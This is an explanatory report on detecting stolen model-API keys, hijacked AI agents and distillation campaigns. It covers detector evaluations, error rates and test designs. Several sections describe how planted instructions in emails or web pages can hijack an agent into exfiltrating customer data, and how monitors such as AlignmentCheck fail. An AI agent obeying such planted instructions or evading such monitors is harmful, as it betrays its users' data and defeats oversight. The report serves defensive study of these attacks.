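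Suppose hardware engineers produce 2% of all accesses at a company but 60% of accesses to a certain design document. The lift is 60% ÷ 2%, or 30, so an engineer who opens it looks normal. If payroll staff produce 1% of all accesses but 0.01% of accesses to this document, the lift is 0.01, and a payroll clerk who opens it gets a high anomaly score. An access is suspicious because of the combination of job and document, not because the document is rare or the job is unusual.

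#### The red-team test

Fifteen employees volunteered to act as attackers for two weeks. Each chose a goal, such as finding plans for the company's next device, unpublished AI research or undisclosed security flaws. They used their normal access and received no detailed plan, so the designers couldn't tailor the attacks to the detector. Investigators later matched the volunteers' reports to 980 events in the logs: 258 document accesses, 36 table accesses and 686 requests to internal services.

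Facade ranked one attack event so highly that analysts would have found it after auditing fewer than three events per million. If they had audited one event in 100,000, they would have found four attack events, all aimed at the hardware product. At one in 10,000, they would have found signs of three of the four kinds of attack. But Google records about 10 billion events a year after removing repeats, so auditing one in 10,000 would mean checking more than 2,700 events a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

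Facade ranks people instead of events. It groups each person's actions from the past seven days into clusters of similar actions, takes the highest anomaly score in each cluster and adds these up. Suppose one employee makes 50 near-identical requests that score 0.8 each, while another does three different odd things that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A plain sum would give the first employee 40 and the second 2.4. Clustering reduces the first total to 0.8 and leaves the second at 2.4. This could help on a model API, where an agent's repetitive requests would easily dominate a plain sum.

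Facade found three to four of the 15 attackers with ten audits a day and no repeat audits of the same person within a week. Ranking people by their highest, average or total score required orders of magnitude more audits for similar results.

This is an impressive result for such a large company, but it leaves most of the attackers undetected. Ten audits a day for two weeks is 140 audits, and roughly one in 40 would have found a volunteer attacker. Precision is this low, even with a false positive rate below 0.01% of employees per day, because attackers are so rare. The sample is small enough that true recall could be anywhere from about 7% to 50% even if the attackers had acted independently, and some of them worked together. The evaluation assumes that an analyst recognises every attacker who comes up for audit.

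The test also suited the detector because the volunteers looked for information outside their normal area of work, which is what Facade detects. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't catch an employee who misuses files relevant to their own job.

#### The filter for common behaviour

Facade discards a suspicious event if several other people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. For example, a whole team may start using an unfamiliar service when it joins a new project. At the strictest thresholds, the filter cut the false positive rate for requests to internal services by more than a factor of 20. It nearly halved the number of audits needed to find attacks on database tables, but made no noticeable difference for documents.

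Discarding behaviour changes that many users share relies on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That is reasonable for employees but much less safe for API accounts, because one person can open many. A provider that discarded every shared change would avoid a flood of alerts after a harness update, but it could also miss a coordinated campaign. Before discarding a shared change, the provider should check that the accounts belong to established customers with no connection to each other.

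#### Ageing and poisoning

Kantchelian and colleagues at Google normally left 90 days between the end of Facade's training data and the attack exercise, but they also tried gaps of zero, 180 and 365 days. Newer models did slightly better at looser thresholds, but at the strict thresholds where Facade operates, a model trained a year earlier performed about as well as a new one.

A year-old baseline may still not be good enough for an API account. Google updates the information about employees every day and the list of a resource's users with every access, so only the learned relationship between the two stays fixed. A spending baseline contains no such relationship.

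To test poisoning, the researchers copied the attack events into the training data and labelled them normal. With one to four copies, analysts could still find attacks by auditing one event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, they had to audit one in 10,000. At 256 copies or more, the detector did worse than chance. Facade can therefore tolerate a little undetected abuse in its training data but, like other baselines, not a lot.

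#### Inputs that agents lack

Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents. An agent attends no meetings and has no manager or cost centre of its own, so Facade's main description of the "employee" would be empty. Facade could use the owner's colleagues instead, but a developer may run one agent for billing data and another for documentation. Both agents would then have the same colleagues, though they should have very different access.

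Facade also needs a stable identifier for each resource, which a model provider usually lacks. It works better on documents and tables than on web services, perhaps because web addresses identify a resource less precisely. A request to a model API usually contains text rather than a document identifier, so the provider can't list who used the same resource before.

The customer is in a better position, because its harness can record which files, tickets and databases an agent opens. The customer could describe each agent by its owner, its assigned job and the agents that do similar work. A ticket summariser that opened a payroll table would then stand out even if it cost no more than usual. This design is plausible, but the researchers call the choice of inputs for non-human accounts an open question, and nobody has shown that the design would match Facade's results.

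### UEBA evaluations and real cases

Independent error rates for commercial UEBA products are hard to find, so buyers rely largely on simulations and vendors' own figures. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared several methods on a simulated technology company with 200 people, 23 services and 415,040 events a day. Behavioural baselines alone detected 56% of the attacks, with 317 false alerts a day. When limited to ten false alerts a day, they detected 7%.

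Combining weak signals about the same person or device worked much better. Canale's method keeps a risk score r for each one and updates it with every new signal:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s ÷ (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day that its rule fires across the company. A signal of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.04 if the rule fires 190 times a day. Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 produce a risk of 0.8, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Risk halves every six hours, so old signals gradually stop counting.

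Within the same budget of ten false alerts, this method detected 49% of attacks. Suppressing rules that often fired on harmless activity raised the figure to 63%, and passing some of the risk between linked people, devices and services raised it to 71%. A model API provider could similarly combine a new TLS fingerprint, a new harness and a jump in spending. The method would give little weight to a harness that thousands of customers adopted on the same day.

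Canale describes these as best-case results, because the simulated company logs everything and can link every record to an identity. When the company grew tenfold and the budget stayed at ten, recall fell by half. Tuning the rules also cut recall on new types of attack by two thirds. On a real set of login records, the methods found staged attacks within the budget only once.

Canale also tested whether a language model could review the alerts before an analyst saw them. The model dismissed 90% of the false alerts, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks it was shown. A provider that uses a model this way should count those attacks as missed, even though the first detector found them.

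Microsoft's paper *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a related system, an agent that investigates existing security incidents and looks for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. Over 120 days, 208 customer organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1%.

This is far higher than Facade's few percent, but Microsoft's agent investigates incidents that other detectors have already flagged and prioritised, so its base rate is much higher. UEBA is also only one of its inputs. Tens of thousands of organisations have the system, but only a few grade its alerts, and those few may not be typical. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about attackers first gaining access, the category closest to a stolen API key. This is partly because unusual but harmless logins can look the same.

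Customers graded only the alerts that the system raised, so their grades don't measure recall. Freitas and Gharib estimated recall separately by hiding some of the alerts from ten complex incidents and checking whether the agent could recover the missing activity. Average recall was 0.66, but this test used a newer model than the one customers had graded.

Sessions run by AI agents appear to be harder. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector for agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of the sessions it sent them to be real problems, most often exposed credentials, and 49% to be false positives. In the other 17%, the detector correctly identified attack behaviour, but it was harmless and came mainly from the company's own security testers. Many of the false positives came from agents analysing large codebases, which is work that customers buy coding agents to do.

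In a 2012 study of fraud in US financial firms, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme found that insiders had been stealing for an average of about 32 months before their employers noticed. Audits, customer complaints and suspicious colleagues exposed most of the cases. Fraud by bank staff is very different from the theft of an API key, which may cause an unexpected bill within days. Still, the study suggests that a provider should make it easy for customers to report odd charges, and should treat those reports as evidence of what its detector missed.

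The evidence from deployed detectors is thinner. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade found several serious and previously unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks, including early reconnaissance. They don't say how many it has found since 2018 or how long each attack had been under way.

### A test plan for a model API

A provider can avoid many of these weaknesses by testing its detector on its own traffic. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends splitting the data by time, testing on attack types absent from the training data, and reporting false alarms at the real base rate. For example, the provider could train on data from January to March, set the threshold on April's data and test on June's. A random split would put sessions from the same week in both the training and test data, which would hide the effect of drift. The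 threshold must stay fixed during the test, because one chosen afterwards would make the detector look better than it is.

The provider should keep at least one harness, and all the customers who use it, out of the training and threshold data, as in a test of client classifiers. The test period should include the release of a popular model. The provider should also run a simple rule, such as a flat spending limit, on the same data. If the rule finds as many thefts with the same number of alerts, the more complicated detector isn't worth using.

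#### Staged key thefts

To measure recall, the provider needs thefts it knows about, so it should ask customers for permission to let testers use copies of their keys, with a spending cap and a way to stop the test immediately. Checking a random sample of accounts the detector didn't flag wouldn't work, because with one compromised account in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

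Some testers should use the keys by hand, some with scripts and some with agents. At least one group should use the same harness and model as the owner, because that is the hardest case for a behavioural detector. As in Google's exercise, the testers should have goals but no detailed instructions from the detector's designers. They should also record every request's identifier, because Siva Kumar and colleagues found it extremely time-consuming to match testers' notes to the logs afterwards.

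If recall is near 80%, a sample of about 60 thefts for each type of client would give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. With 15 thefts, the margin would be about twice as large. The provider would also need about 30,000 independent harmless cases, with no false alerts, to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%. Thirty thousand sessions from a few busy customers wouldn't be enough, because sessions from the same account resemble each other.

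The provider should also measure how long each detection takes and how much the tester has spent by then. In a simulation by Kausar and colleagues, waiting for several kinds of evidence cut false positives from about 49 per run to almost none, but raised the average time to detection from 16 steps to 53. If a detector needs three days of evidence, a thief may exhaust the account's budget before it raises an alert, even if its precision is excellent.

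#### Results for each type of client

Suppose the provider tests 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 run agents. Thefts are equally common among the agent accounts and the rest, and recall is 80% in both groups. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Accounts that run agents | Other accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compromised | 10 | 90 | 100 |
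| Thefts detected | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| False alerts | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| Precision | 7% | 89% | 42% |

Customers who run agents are about 100 times as likely as other customers to get a false alert, even though the combined figures look acceptable. If the provider suspends accounts automatically, it will mostly interrupt legitimate agents. It could set a stricter threshold for these accounts, but recall would probably fall for them, so it should repeat the staged thefts at the new threshold. The results for people and scripts need separate columns too.

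## Detecting a stolen key or a hijacked agent

### How thieves obtain and resell access

A provider that stages thefts to test its detector needs to know what real thefts look like. Thieves take API keys and the session tokens that keep people logged in to websites. A stolen session token lets a thief in without a password or a second login check, because the owner has already passed both.

Many of these credentials come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins and keys from an infected computer. Okta, a company that sells login software, analysed a free sample of such data that criminals released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The sample covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 session tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Okta also concludes that most of the machines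 held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google logins, which also give access to email and documents. The 24 API keys, about one for every 245 machines, are the more relevant figure for a model API.

Owners also publish keys by accident. Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) reports ChatGPT API keys in over 5,000 public code repositories and about 3,000 live websites. Attackers steal other keys through phishing and malicious software packages that copy credentials from developers' machines, according to Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

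Some thieves use the access themselves, while others sell it through relay services, which pass many customers' requests through accounts they control. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one such service from an investigation by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant. It offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in charges. An advertisement reproduced by Unit 42 offers Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, less than $5. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90%. But one reseller with nearly 900 active users relied on promotional credits, so a low price doesn't prove that the access is stolen.

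Losses can mount quickly. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes Google's investigators on charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Sugue reports another incident in which attackers made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. These cases come from companies that respond to serious incidents, so they are probably much larger than a typical theft.

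### How soon someone tries an exposed key

Researchers at the security company Entro deliberately published working Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit (Cabra, *LLMjacking in the Wild*; GBHackers, April 2025). The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest.

Cabra doesn't say how many keys Entro published, so the average could come from only a few. The keys also gave access to a general cloud account, and thieves may look for a model provider's own keys more or less eagerly. Most importantly, the first person to test a key may not be a thief. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, the first tests also came within minutes, but almost all came from a single company. Other keys in the same exercise went untested for days.

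The 17 minutes therefore measure how quickly somebody notices a published key, not how quickly a thief runs up a bill. Entro later saw hundreds of attempts to run models, but Cabra gives no time for the first. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers added exposed credentials to a relay service within minutes, so an owner should immediately treat a published key as stolen. Infostealer data can take much longer to reach a buyer. Okta found tokens still valid months after the malware had collected them.

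### What changes when a thief takes over

Thieves often explore an account before they spend anything. In Entro's experiment, one checked how much the AWS account normally spent, and another sent nine requests in a row to find out which models were available. Sysdig describes similar checks in the first documented thefts of model access, in mid-2024. Such checks are a useful early sign of theft on a key that has been used to call the same model for months. They are a weaker sign on a developer's key, because some legitimate tools also list the available models when they start.

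The client software may change too. Most of the requests using Entro's keys came from Python libraries, but some came from a web browser, which would be very odd for a nightly script's key. Unit 42 lists the default header of the Go programming language's web library among its signs of theft. Many legitimate programs send it too, so it is suspicious only on an account that doesn't normally use Go.

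A request from an unfamiliar network is evidence of theft, but a request from a familiar location is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Okta found that tools for using stolen sessions let the thief choose a proxy, which can defeat a check for implausible travel. Sometimes the network doesn't change at all. Tom's Hardware reported that an attacker who never had a Google Cloud customer's key found an application the customer had published months earlier and sent requests through it. Every request carried the customer's key and came from the customer's service.

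Thieves also change account settings. Unit 42 has seen them remove billing limits and switch off alerts and logging. Google's investigators found that thieves had switched on AI services that several victims had never used, and they advise treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. These changes appear in the cloud account's administrative log, not in the model traffic. They are rare in normal use, so alerts on them should produce far fewer false positives than alerts on spending.

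A relay service's customers work at different hours on unrelated projects, so a resold key should show activity around the clock and an unusual mix of subjects. None of these investigations measured either effect. The subject of the prompts can help detect even a single thief, if someone is allowed to read them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

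### Which simple rule would have caught a real theft

In *Urgent*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small app says they normally spent about $3 a month on the Gemini API but were charged $4,897.03 for 1–20 June 2026. Nearly all of the charge came from about 1.65 million requests made with one key in under two days, peaking at about 75 a second. The owner says they did not authorise these requests.

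Each request therefore cost about 0.3 cents. If the traffic was spread evenly over two days, it cost about $1.70 a minute, and at the peak rate it cost about $13 a minute. Three simple rules would have reached their limits at these times after the misuse began:

| Alert when | At the average rate | At the peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| A day's spending passes $1 (ten times normal) | 35 seconds | 4 seconds |
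| A day's spending passes $10 | 6 minutes | 45 seconds |
| One session passes $200 | 2 hours | 15 minutes |

The $1 limit is the fastest, but it would also raise an alert whenever the owner spent an afternoon testing a new feature, so the $10 limit is better for this account. The $10 limit would be too low for a startup described by Techzine, which normally spent about $180 a month, or $6 a day, on Google services. In February 2026, charges on the startup's key reached $82,314 in two days. Ten times its daily average is $60, which the thief would have passed in about two minutes at an even pace. A reasonable rule for small accounts is to alert at $10 or ten times the daily average, whichever is higher.

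These times assume that each charge reaches the rule immediately. If usage figures arrive five minutes late, the $10 alert reaches the app's owner after about 11 minutes at the average rate, when the bill is about $19. If they arrive 12 hours late, the bill is over $1,200. The customer in the Tom's Hardware case got a budget alert the next morning, after Google had charged the customer's card A$10,000. For large, sudden thefts like these, getting usage data quickly therefore matters more than using a sophisticated statistic.

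In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the owner of a prototype reports about $6,000 of misuse in 40 minutes, or about $150 a minute. At that rate, even a five-minute delay in alerting the owner would have cost about $750. Nobody had used the project for five months, so the owner could have disabled the key without interrupting anything.

### A thief who uses little

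A small theft is much harder to detect, especially if the owner already runs agents, whose traffic can hide even a large one. In March 2026, a thief took an API key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, from a researcher's exposed server. Over three weeks, the thief used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day (METR, 2026).

METR's staff were used to huge evaluation runs and to error messages about rate limits, many of them spurious. Not every user of the internal dashboard could see the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. The model's developer had given METR free credits, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

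A more cautious thief might use only $5 a day. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) says billing alerts may miss "low and slow" use, though it predicts that most thieves will take as much as they can before losing access. That is plausible, but owners mostly discover the large thefts, so nobody knows how common the small ones are.

Suppose an account's agents cost $60 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $40, and a thief adds $5 a day. To find a shift that small in the average with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, a detector needs this many days of data:

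n = ((3.72 + 0.84) × 40 ÷ 5)² ≈ 1,330

The numbers 3.72 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve for those two rates. The answer is more than three and a half years, even if the owner's habits never change. If the thief instead takes the separate key of a ticket summariser that costs an average of $5 a day, with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the theft raises spending to ten standard deviations above normal on the first day.

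The other signals are weak here as well. The thief may use the same coding agent as the owner. A session from a new network could come from a thief or from a developer working in a hotel. If the provider keeps hashes of prompts, it can see that the session concerns an unfamiliar project, but the owner may have just started a new one.

A customer with a gateway has a much better test that needs no baseline. If all authorised requests pass through the gateway, its log should match the provider's usage record. If the gateway logged 41,200 requests last week and the provider billed 41,260, somebody sent the other 60 directly, however ordinary they look. The test fails if some staff are allowed to bypass the gateway, and it can't detect someone using a developer's stolen gateway login.

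### What changes when an attacker hijacks an agent

An agent reads web pages, emails and files, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. If the model follows these instructions, the key, network and harness stay the same. The gateway's log also still matches the provider's record, because the agent itself sent every request.

A hijacked agent can be detected only by which tools it calls, what it passes to them and where it sends data. For example, a ticket summariser normally reads a ticket and writes a summary. If a planted instruction makes it look up a customer list and email the list to an outside address, the hijacking adds two tool calls and perhaps a few cents, so comparing its spending with a baseline won't detect the change.

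The customer can judge these actions better than the provider, because the provider often can't tell whether an address belongs to the customer's accountant or to a stranger.

### False positive rates of hijacking detectors

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, far more than a company should expect among its own sessions, and no evaluation varied that share.

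They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs, and AgentDojo supplied recorded runs of real models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 harmless. Three of the detectors were classifiers they trained on AgentDrift. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. In it, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions and judges whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. The last column assumes that attackers have hijacked 2% of sessions.

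| Detector | Benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as number of calls | AgentDrift | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| General behaviour and tool names | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| General behaviour and order of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |
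| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |

Most alerts would be false in every row, and 2% may well be too high for a real company. At 0.1%, the second detector's precision falls to 0.4%. The rates also depend heavily on which harmless sessions are tested. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

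Some detectors score much better. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a neural network that made 26 errors on 1,722 AgentDrift runs. It raised 14 false alarms, about 1.5% of the runs without a successful attack. Of its 12 misses, 11 were delayed or partial hijackings, with one or two bad steps in an otherwise normal run. The bad steps were mostly routine operations, such as moving an email to a folder.

Abbasi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a company would get such scores in practice. They rebuilt DriftNet's design, trained it and other detectors on AgentDrift, and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than guessing. A classifier that read the full text of every step was nearly perfect on AgentDrift, but largely because it had learned signs of how the dataset's makers generated it. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs and 5%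 of the hijacked ones.

AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark, but it still separated hijacked runs from normal ones well on AgentDojo (AUROC 0.93). Comparing actions with the user's request is therefore the most promising approach tested, though Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. The choice of model also matters a lot. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false positive rate was 4% on one benchmark and 31% on the other.

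Other detectors scan what the agent reads instead of what it does. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0% to over 90% on harmless tool outputs. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. A buyer who tested it only on web pages would have missed this problem.

Whoever runs the model can also examine its internal activity. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), a small classifier trained on the internal activity of the open model Qwen3-8B caught 97% of hijackings at a false positive rate of 5%. If 2% of cases were hijackings, only about 28% of the cases it flagged would be real ones. A customer who rents a closed model can't use this method.

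### Loops, new assignments and hijackings

Agents also behave strangely for harmless reasons. Suppose a server error makes the ticket summariser request the same ticket 400 times. Its spending jumps, but it keeps calling the same tool with the same input and sends no data to new destinations. A counter for repeated calls would identify this loop without machine learning.

A new assignment looks much more like a hijacking. If the company asks the summariser to check refunds as well, it will start to use an unfamiliar database. Abbasi and colleagues measured how unfamiliar tools affect a detector by hiding all the tool names at test time. This raised the false positive rate of the detector that used the order of tool calls from 4.5% to 74%. The rate stayed between 5% and 7% when they had randomly hidden some tool names during training. A company that often gives its agents new tools should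 ask whether a vendor trained its detector this way.

The order of events can help to tell a hijacked agent from one with a new assignment. A new assignment normally begins with a message from the user or a change to the agent's settings, whereas a hijacking begins after the agent has read something from outside. But users often tell agents to act on what they read, for instance to deal with the requests in an inbox. If an agent then forwards an invoice to a new address, its actions are the same whether the request came from the real accountant or an impostor, so someone has to check the address against the company's records.

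In the table below, "behaviour" means the account's traffic and the agent's actions. It doesn't include gateway logs, task records or the owner's answer to a question.

| Cases to tell apart | Signals that separate them | Is behaviour enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy thief and the owner's steady script | Spending, unfamiliar models, new client software | Usually |
| Heavy thief and a large new job by the owner | Changes to limits and logging; the owner's answer | **No** |
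| Light thief and the owner's own agent, with the same tools | Requests missing from the gateway's log | **No** |
| Abuse through the owner's exposed application and a surge of real customers | Subject matter, if the provider or owner may read it | Sometimes |
| Thief running an agent and a hijacked agent | Network and client software; the gateway's log | Usually |
| Hijacked agent and an agent in a loop | New tools or destinations, as opposed to repeated calls | Usually |
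| Hijacked agent and an agent on a new assignment | What came just before the change; the task record | **No** |
| Hijacked agent that uses only familiar tools and destinations, and a normal run | The user's actual request; the source of the instruction | **No** |

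## Finding abuse spread across many accounts

A per-account baseline helps little with an account opened for abuse, because the account has no history of legitimate use. Someone who controls thousands of such accounts can also keep the activity on each one low.

The best-documented abuse of this kind is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation becomes abuse when a rival does it covertly, against the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

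That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The small software company's coding agent, which sends 150 requests to fix a bug, would pass that total on its fifth bug. Anthropic hasn't published how widely the accounts differed or how long the campaigns lasted. An account that sent 670 requests in a day would average one every two minutes, while one that spread them over six months would average fewer than four a day.

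Moonshot's accounts were much more active than the average. Its campaign had 3.4 million exchanges and only "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 exchanges per account, compared with an average of about 560 for the other two campaigns. A few thousand requests would be unusual for a hobbyist but normal for a business that runs agents.

Comparing each account with similar accounts doesn't solve the problem either. If a provider chooses peers by type of work, it will tend to compare a campaign's accounts with each other. In a group of three hundred campaign accounts and thirty genuine data analysts, the campaign accounts would largely determine what counts as normal.

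### Linking accounts and scoring the group

A detector can look for accounts that resemble each other too closely. It first describes each account by features that don't depend on volume, such as prompt structure, active hours, payment method and infrastructure. It then treats shared behaviour as evidence, whereas Google's Facade discards behaviour that several people share, on the assumption that few accounts are compromised together.

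An ordinary hash of a prompt changes completely when one word changes, so it can't match two variations of the same prompt. The detector can instead remove names and numbers, cut the prompt into overlapping runs of five words and hash each run. Two prompts that differ by a few words will still have most of their hashes in common.

Timing data also needs adjusting before accounts are compared, because most office workers are active at the same hours. The detector can subtract the usual daily and weekly pattern and compare what remains. If one program distributes work to many accounts, they may all stop sending requests in the same minute when it crashes. They may also take turns, with one account starting as another reaches its limit.

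The detector then measures how similar two accounts are. Rare features should count for more than common ones, so one reasonable measure gives each feature a weight:

weight = log₁₀(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts with the feature)

similarity = total weight of features that both accounts have ÷ total weight of features that either account has

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts. Two of them belong to a distillation campaign, and two others belong to unrelated customers who use the same popular coding agent. All figures are invented.

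| Feature | Accounts with the feature | Weight | Campaign's two accounts | Two unrelated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's opening template | 100,000 | 1 | Neither has it | Both have it |
| Coding agent's list of tools | 100,000 | 1 | Neither has it | Both have it |
| Client library | 100,000 for each library | 1 | Different | Same |
| Network | 1,000 for each network | 3 | Different | Different |
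| Unusual set of instructions | 100 | 4 | Both have it | Neither has it |
| Payment card | 10 for the campaign's card, 1 for each customer's | 5 or 6 | Same | Different |

The campaign's accounts share features with a total weight of 9 (4 + 5). Their different libraries and networks add 8, so their similarity is 9 ÷ 17, or 0.53. The two customers share features with a total weight of 3, and their different networks and cards add 18, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14. If every feature counted equally, the customers would wrongly appear more similar (0.43) than the campaign's accounts (0.33).

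The result depends heavily on the payment card. If the campaign used a different card for each account, its similarity would fall to 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17, hardly higher than the customers'. An operator can therefore remove much of the evidence by paying for separate cards, networks and sign-up details, though this makes a large campaign more expensive.

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare. The detector can keep an index of rare features and compare only accounts that share at least one. It then links each pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, say 0.4, and treats each set of linked accounts as a group.

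Chains of links can put unrelated accounts in the same group. Account A may share a card with B, and B may share a template with C, although A and C have nothing to do with each other. Requiring each member to be linked to several others in the group prevents most such chains, but it also drops accounts that have few links to the rest of a real campaign.

Finally, the detector scores the group as a whole. Useful measures include its total volume, the share of requests devoted to a few narrow tasks, the age of the accounts and how closely their timing matches. Weak signs are much more useful for judging a group than a single account. Suppose 2% of harmless accounts and 10% of a campaign's accounts reach their usage limit on their first day. Flagging every account that did so would miss 90% of the campaign's accounts and produce about 20,000 false alerts per million harmless accounts. But among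 100 linked campaign accounts, about ten would show the sign, while only about one in 29,000 groups of 100 unrelated harmless accounts would have ten or more.

That calculation assumes that the harmless accounts behave independently, but linked ones often don't. For example, a hundred customers who start using the same agent on the day it goes on sale may all reach their limits together.

### How copies of a popular agent differ from a campaign

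Every copy of a coding agent sends the same opening template, offers the same tools and changes its behaviour when the harness is updated, so unrelated users of the same agent look alike. The weights reduce this problem for a popular agent but make it worse for a less common one. Suppose a small vendor sells a data-analysis agent to 100 customers, who each use their own provider account. Their traffic shares the vendor's template and servers (a weight of 4 each) and the same client library (1), and only their payment cards differ (6 each). Any two of these customers have a similarity of 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43, which is above the threshold, so the detector would link all 100.

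The main remedy is to remove the agent's own text before comparing prompts. What remains from ordinary customers should concern their own data and questions, while what remains from a campaign is more likely to be variations on a few tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow capability.

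| Evidence | Customers of one agent | Accounts in a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt after removing the agent's template | Different projects | Variations on a few tasks |
| Payment and registration | Mostly unrelated | Often shared or similar |
| Timing | Follows each customer's own work | Synchronised, or passed from one account to the next |
| After the provider bans one account | The others carry on as before | Another account takes over its work |
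| Who can explain the similarity | The agent's vendor | Nobody the provider can verify |

These are tendencies, and some legitimate groups would fail most of the tests. A company that evaluates models may send the same narrow questions from many accounts, on one schedule and with one payment card. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that distillation is hard to tell from benchmarking or from a large company's normal use. The only difference may be that an evaluator scores the answers and a distiller trains on them, which the provider can't see in the traffic.

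Mistakes about groups also affect many people at once. If a provider examines 10,000 harmless groups with an average of 500 accounts each and wrongly bans 0.1% of the groups, it cuts off about 5,000 accounts. A provider should therefore report how many accounts its mistakes affect as well as how many groups.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described

Anthropic's three cases left different kinds of evidence. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges, but its accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks they were dividing the work to increase capacity and avoid detection. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the models, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected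 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A rapid switch to a new model is weak evidence of abuse by itself, because ordinary developers also try new models on the day they are released. It is stronger evidence when hundreds of linked accounts switch together and keep sending the same kinds of prompt.

Anthropic recognised partly from behaviour that the accounts were working together, but it relied on other evidence to identify who controlled them. It traced request metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of the activity with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but it hasn't published the records outsiders would need to check them, or said how many innocent accounts its methods linked by mistake.

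OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to obtain protected reasoning, the internal record of a model's work on a task. OpenAI first saw a low level of activity at the start of July 2026. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. No sensible limit on an account's volume would have caught an average of about four prompts per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

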